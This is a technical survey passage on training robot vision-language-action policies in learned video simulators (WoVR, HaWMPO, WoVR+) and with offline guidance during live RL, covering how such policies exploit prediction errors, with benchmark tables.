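A learned simulator, also called a world model, predicts the next camera images from recent images and the robot's commands. The policy acts on these predicted images, and a second model judges whether the task succeeded. The starting images come from data, and the actions come from the current policy. Models trained on earlier episodes supply everything an environment would return. *World-Env* (2025) is an early system of this kind for VLAs. It generates several imagined episodes from each starting image and updates the policy with a form of PPO.

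*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapts a video generator with about 5 billion parameters, which produces 23 frames per second, so a 512-frame attempt takes about 22 seconds. A small image classifier supplies a reward of 0 or 1 for GRPO, and it performed about as well as a much slower vision-language judge.

Each method received the same 2,500 episodes in LIBERO's ordinary simulator for each of LIBERO's four task sets. Live GRPO learned from these episodes directly, while WoVR and an earlier method, WMPO, used them to train a simulator and then trained the policy inside it. The table shows average success for OpenVLA-OFT after SFT on either one demonstration per task or the full set of demonstrations.

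| Training after SFT | One demonstration | Full demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 88.1% |
| Live GRPO | 44.6% | 89.7% |
| WMPO | 50.9% | 92.4% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 96.0% |

A learned simulator can get more out of a small number of episodes, but it isn't necessarily better for training when live episodes are plentiful. On LIBERO-Long, WoVR raised the one-demonstration policy from 13.8% to 35.8%, whereas live training in SimpleVLA-RL raised a similar policy from 17.1% to 91.7%, presumably with many more episodes. Learned simulators are therefore mainly useful for physical robots, where every episode takes a person's time.

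### How policies exploit prediction errors

In one of WoVR's examples, the video model shows the gripper picking up an object, but the gripper misses it when the same commands are run in the real environment. The judge scores the generated video as a success, so GRPO makes those commands more likely. A similar problem arose when navigation agents learned to slide along simulated walls, but a learned simulator can make new errors whenever the policy tries something new.

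Errors also grow over an episode because the model predicts each set of frames from its own earlier predictions. In WoVR's tests, a standard measure of visual difference from the true video rose from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.091 over 512. A world model trained purely on expert demonstrations also tends to predict success whatever the robot does, as *WorldGuide* (2026) explains. Reference plans or perfect demonstrations alone are therefore a poor basis for a learned simulator, which also needs recordings of failures.

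Jiang and colleagues start some imagined attempts from recorded situations just before a difficult moment, so the video model has fewer frames to predict. They collect 1,500 episodes in the real environment with the original policy, then return once to collect another 1,000 with the improved policy and use these to update the video model.

That second collection may be very important. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, reran WoVR without it and averaged 60.9% on three of the LIBERO sets, whereas the original results average 80.8% on the same sets. Both starting policies scored about 49%. The runs may differ in other ways, such as the amount of training, but the 20-point gap suggests that a learned simulator needs fresh episodes as the policy changes.

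HaWMPO keeps the video model fixed and trains another model to estimate how unreliable each predicted clip is. If this score is H, the reward becomes

$$\hat R = (1-\alpha H)\,R.$$

With α at 0.3, an apparent success with an H of 0.6 receives a reward of 0.82 instead of 1. The method averaged 63.7%, 2.8 points more than the WoVR rerun, but the team chose α separately for each task set based on its results on that set. On a physical robot, the method succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for SFT, so the difference could easily be due to chance. When every imagined attempt in a group succeeds, only H separates their rewards, so GRPO's rescaling may cause training to favour movements that are easy for the video model to predict, whether or not they work better.

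In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several cameras and longer tasks. Their video model's visual error for the main camera was 0.21 on a policy's exploratory actions and 0.15 on recorded demonstrations, though the clips differed. They responded partly by making exploration smoother. They add the same random shift to every command in a block, because a separate shift for each command makes the arm jitter and the predictions worse.

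For a task with several stages, attempts imagined by a video model start from recorded images of the beginning of each stage and are rewarded only for completing that stage. If each stage succeeds 60% of the time, only 22% of full attempts at a four-stage task reach the fourth stage. When attempts start at every stage, a quarter of them start at the fourth, and for those the video model doesn't have to predict the first three. On a physical robot that packages a phone in four stages, success rose from 30% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to 75%. The average gain was 16.7 points over six physical tasks and 21.1 points over two simulated tasks.

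These gains show that practice in a learned simulator can transfer to a real robot. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, reports the same result for PlayWorld, which learns its simulator from a robot's undirected play. But most of the comparisons are with SFT, so they don't show whether the policy would have learned more if the same real episodes had been used for corrections, as in RoboAgent's second stage.

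### Stored data as a guide during live training

The remaining methods keep the whole live loop and use demonstrations to shorten it. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, worked with the OpenVLA pick-and-place task and tests of Liu, Gao and colleagues. They first trained a reference model with SFT on 2,000 demonstrations. They then trained a new policy with live PPO and added a penalty for disagreeing with the reference model:

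$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The weight β stays at 0.6 for the first 100,000 simulator steps, then falls steadily to 0 at step 300,000, after which the policy learns from the live reward alone. A second version replaces the penalty with ordinary SFT on the demonstrations during PPO. A third simply starts PPO from the SFT model. The table shows success rates in per cent.

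| Training | Simulator steps | Training conditions | New visuals | New language | New positions and movements | Average of changed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 82 | 74 | 60 | 46 | 62 |
| PPO | 1 million | 75 | 65 | 62 | 67 | 64 |
| PPO, started from SFT | 1 million | 87 | 78 | 69 | 51 | 69 |
| PPO with demonstrations | 1 million | 91 | 74 | 73 | 74 | 74 |
| PPO with reference model | 1 million | 93 | 76 | 76 | 79 | 77 |
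| PPO | 2 million | 92 | 76 | 75 | 82 | 77 |

Training with guidance from the reference model reached the same average robustness as plain PPO in half the simulator steps. The saving in total computation is smaller, because producing the demonstrations and training the reference model also take computation, and both models must process the images while β is above 0.

Unlike the demonstrations, the reference model can provide guidance in any situation the live policy reaches. In this it is somewhat like DAgger's expert, but it may be wrong in situations its demonstrations never covered. That may be why Poyarkov and colleagues removed the penalty early. Keeping it throughout gave 86% in the training conditions and 75% on the changed tests, no better than removing it.

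Starting from the SFT model prepared the arm poorly for new positions and movements. After a million steps, that policy scored 51% on them, below plain PPO's 67%. The authors suggest that a policy fitted closely to demonstrations is harder to change. For household planners, by contrast, better SFT led to better final results, but those planners needed SFT to succeed at all. Every arm policy, including plain PPO, began with a short warm-up on demonstrations.

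The size of the saving is uncertain because each result comes from only one or two training runs. A weaker penalty, with β at 0.1, gave 68% in training conditions and 52% on the changed tests. Both are below plain PPO at the same number of steps, although one would expect a weak penalty to score between no penalty and a strong one. Either the weak penalty hurts performance or results vary by more than ten points between runs.

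Another option is to use stored answers first and live interaction afterwards. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mano Technical Report*, trained a computer-use agent with SFT, then with a stored-answer reward, then in live browsers and desktops. Its score on OSWorld-Verified, a set of computer tasks, was 32.7 after SFT. The live stage raised the score by 7.9 points to 41.6, so the stored-answer stage must have added about one point. The stored-answer stage may also have made the live stage more productive, but most of the measured gain came from interaction. In the live stage, the team collected episodes, filtered out noisy ones and then trained on the rest, rather than updating the model continuously.

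The table sets out what each approach saves and what it leaves unsolved.

| Approach | What it saves | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Patched histories (UI-S1) | All live episodes during training | The policy never sees the results of its mistakes, and valid alternatives count as errors |
| Chained samples (SOLAR-RL) | All live episodes during training | The same, and the steps in a chain need not follow from one another |
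| Offline expert advantage (EIPO) | Live episodes in the final stage | It assumes that a wrong action changes nothing, and it needs an expert for every state |
| Learned simulator (WoVR, HaWMPO, WoVR+) | Most real episodes | Policies can exploit prediction errors, and the model may need new episodes as the policy changes |
| Guided live training (Poyarkov and colleagues) | About half the simulator steps in one study | It still needs a simulator, as well as demonstrations |
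| Stored answers, then live training (Mano) | Possibly some live practice | The live stage still needs working environments and success checks |
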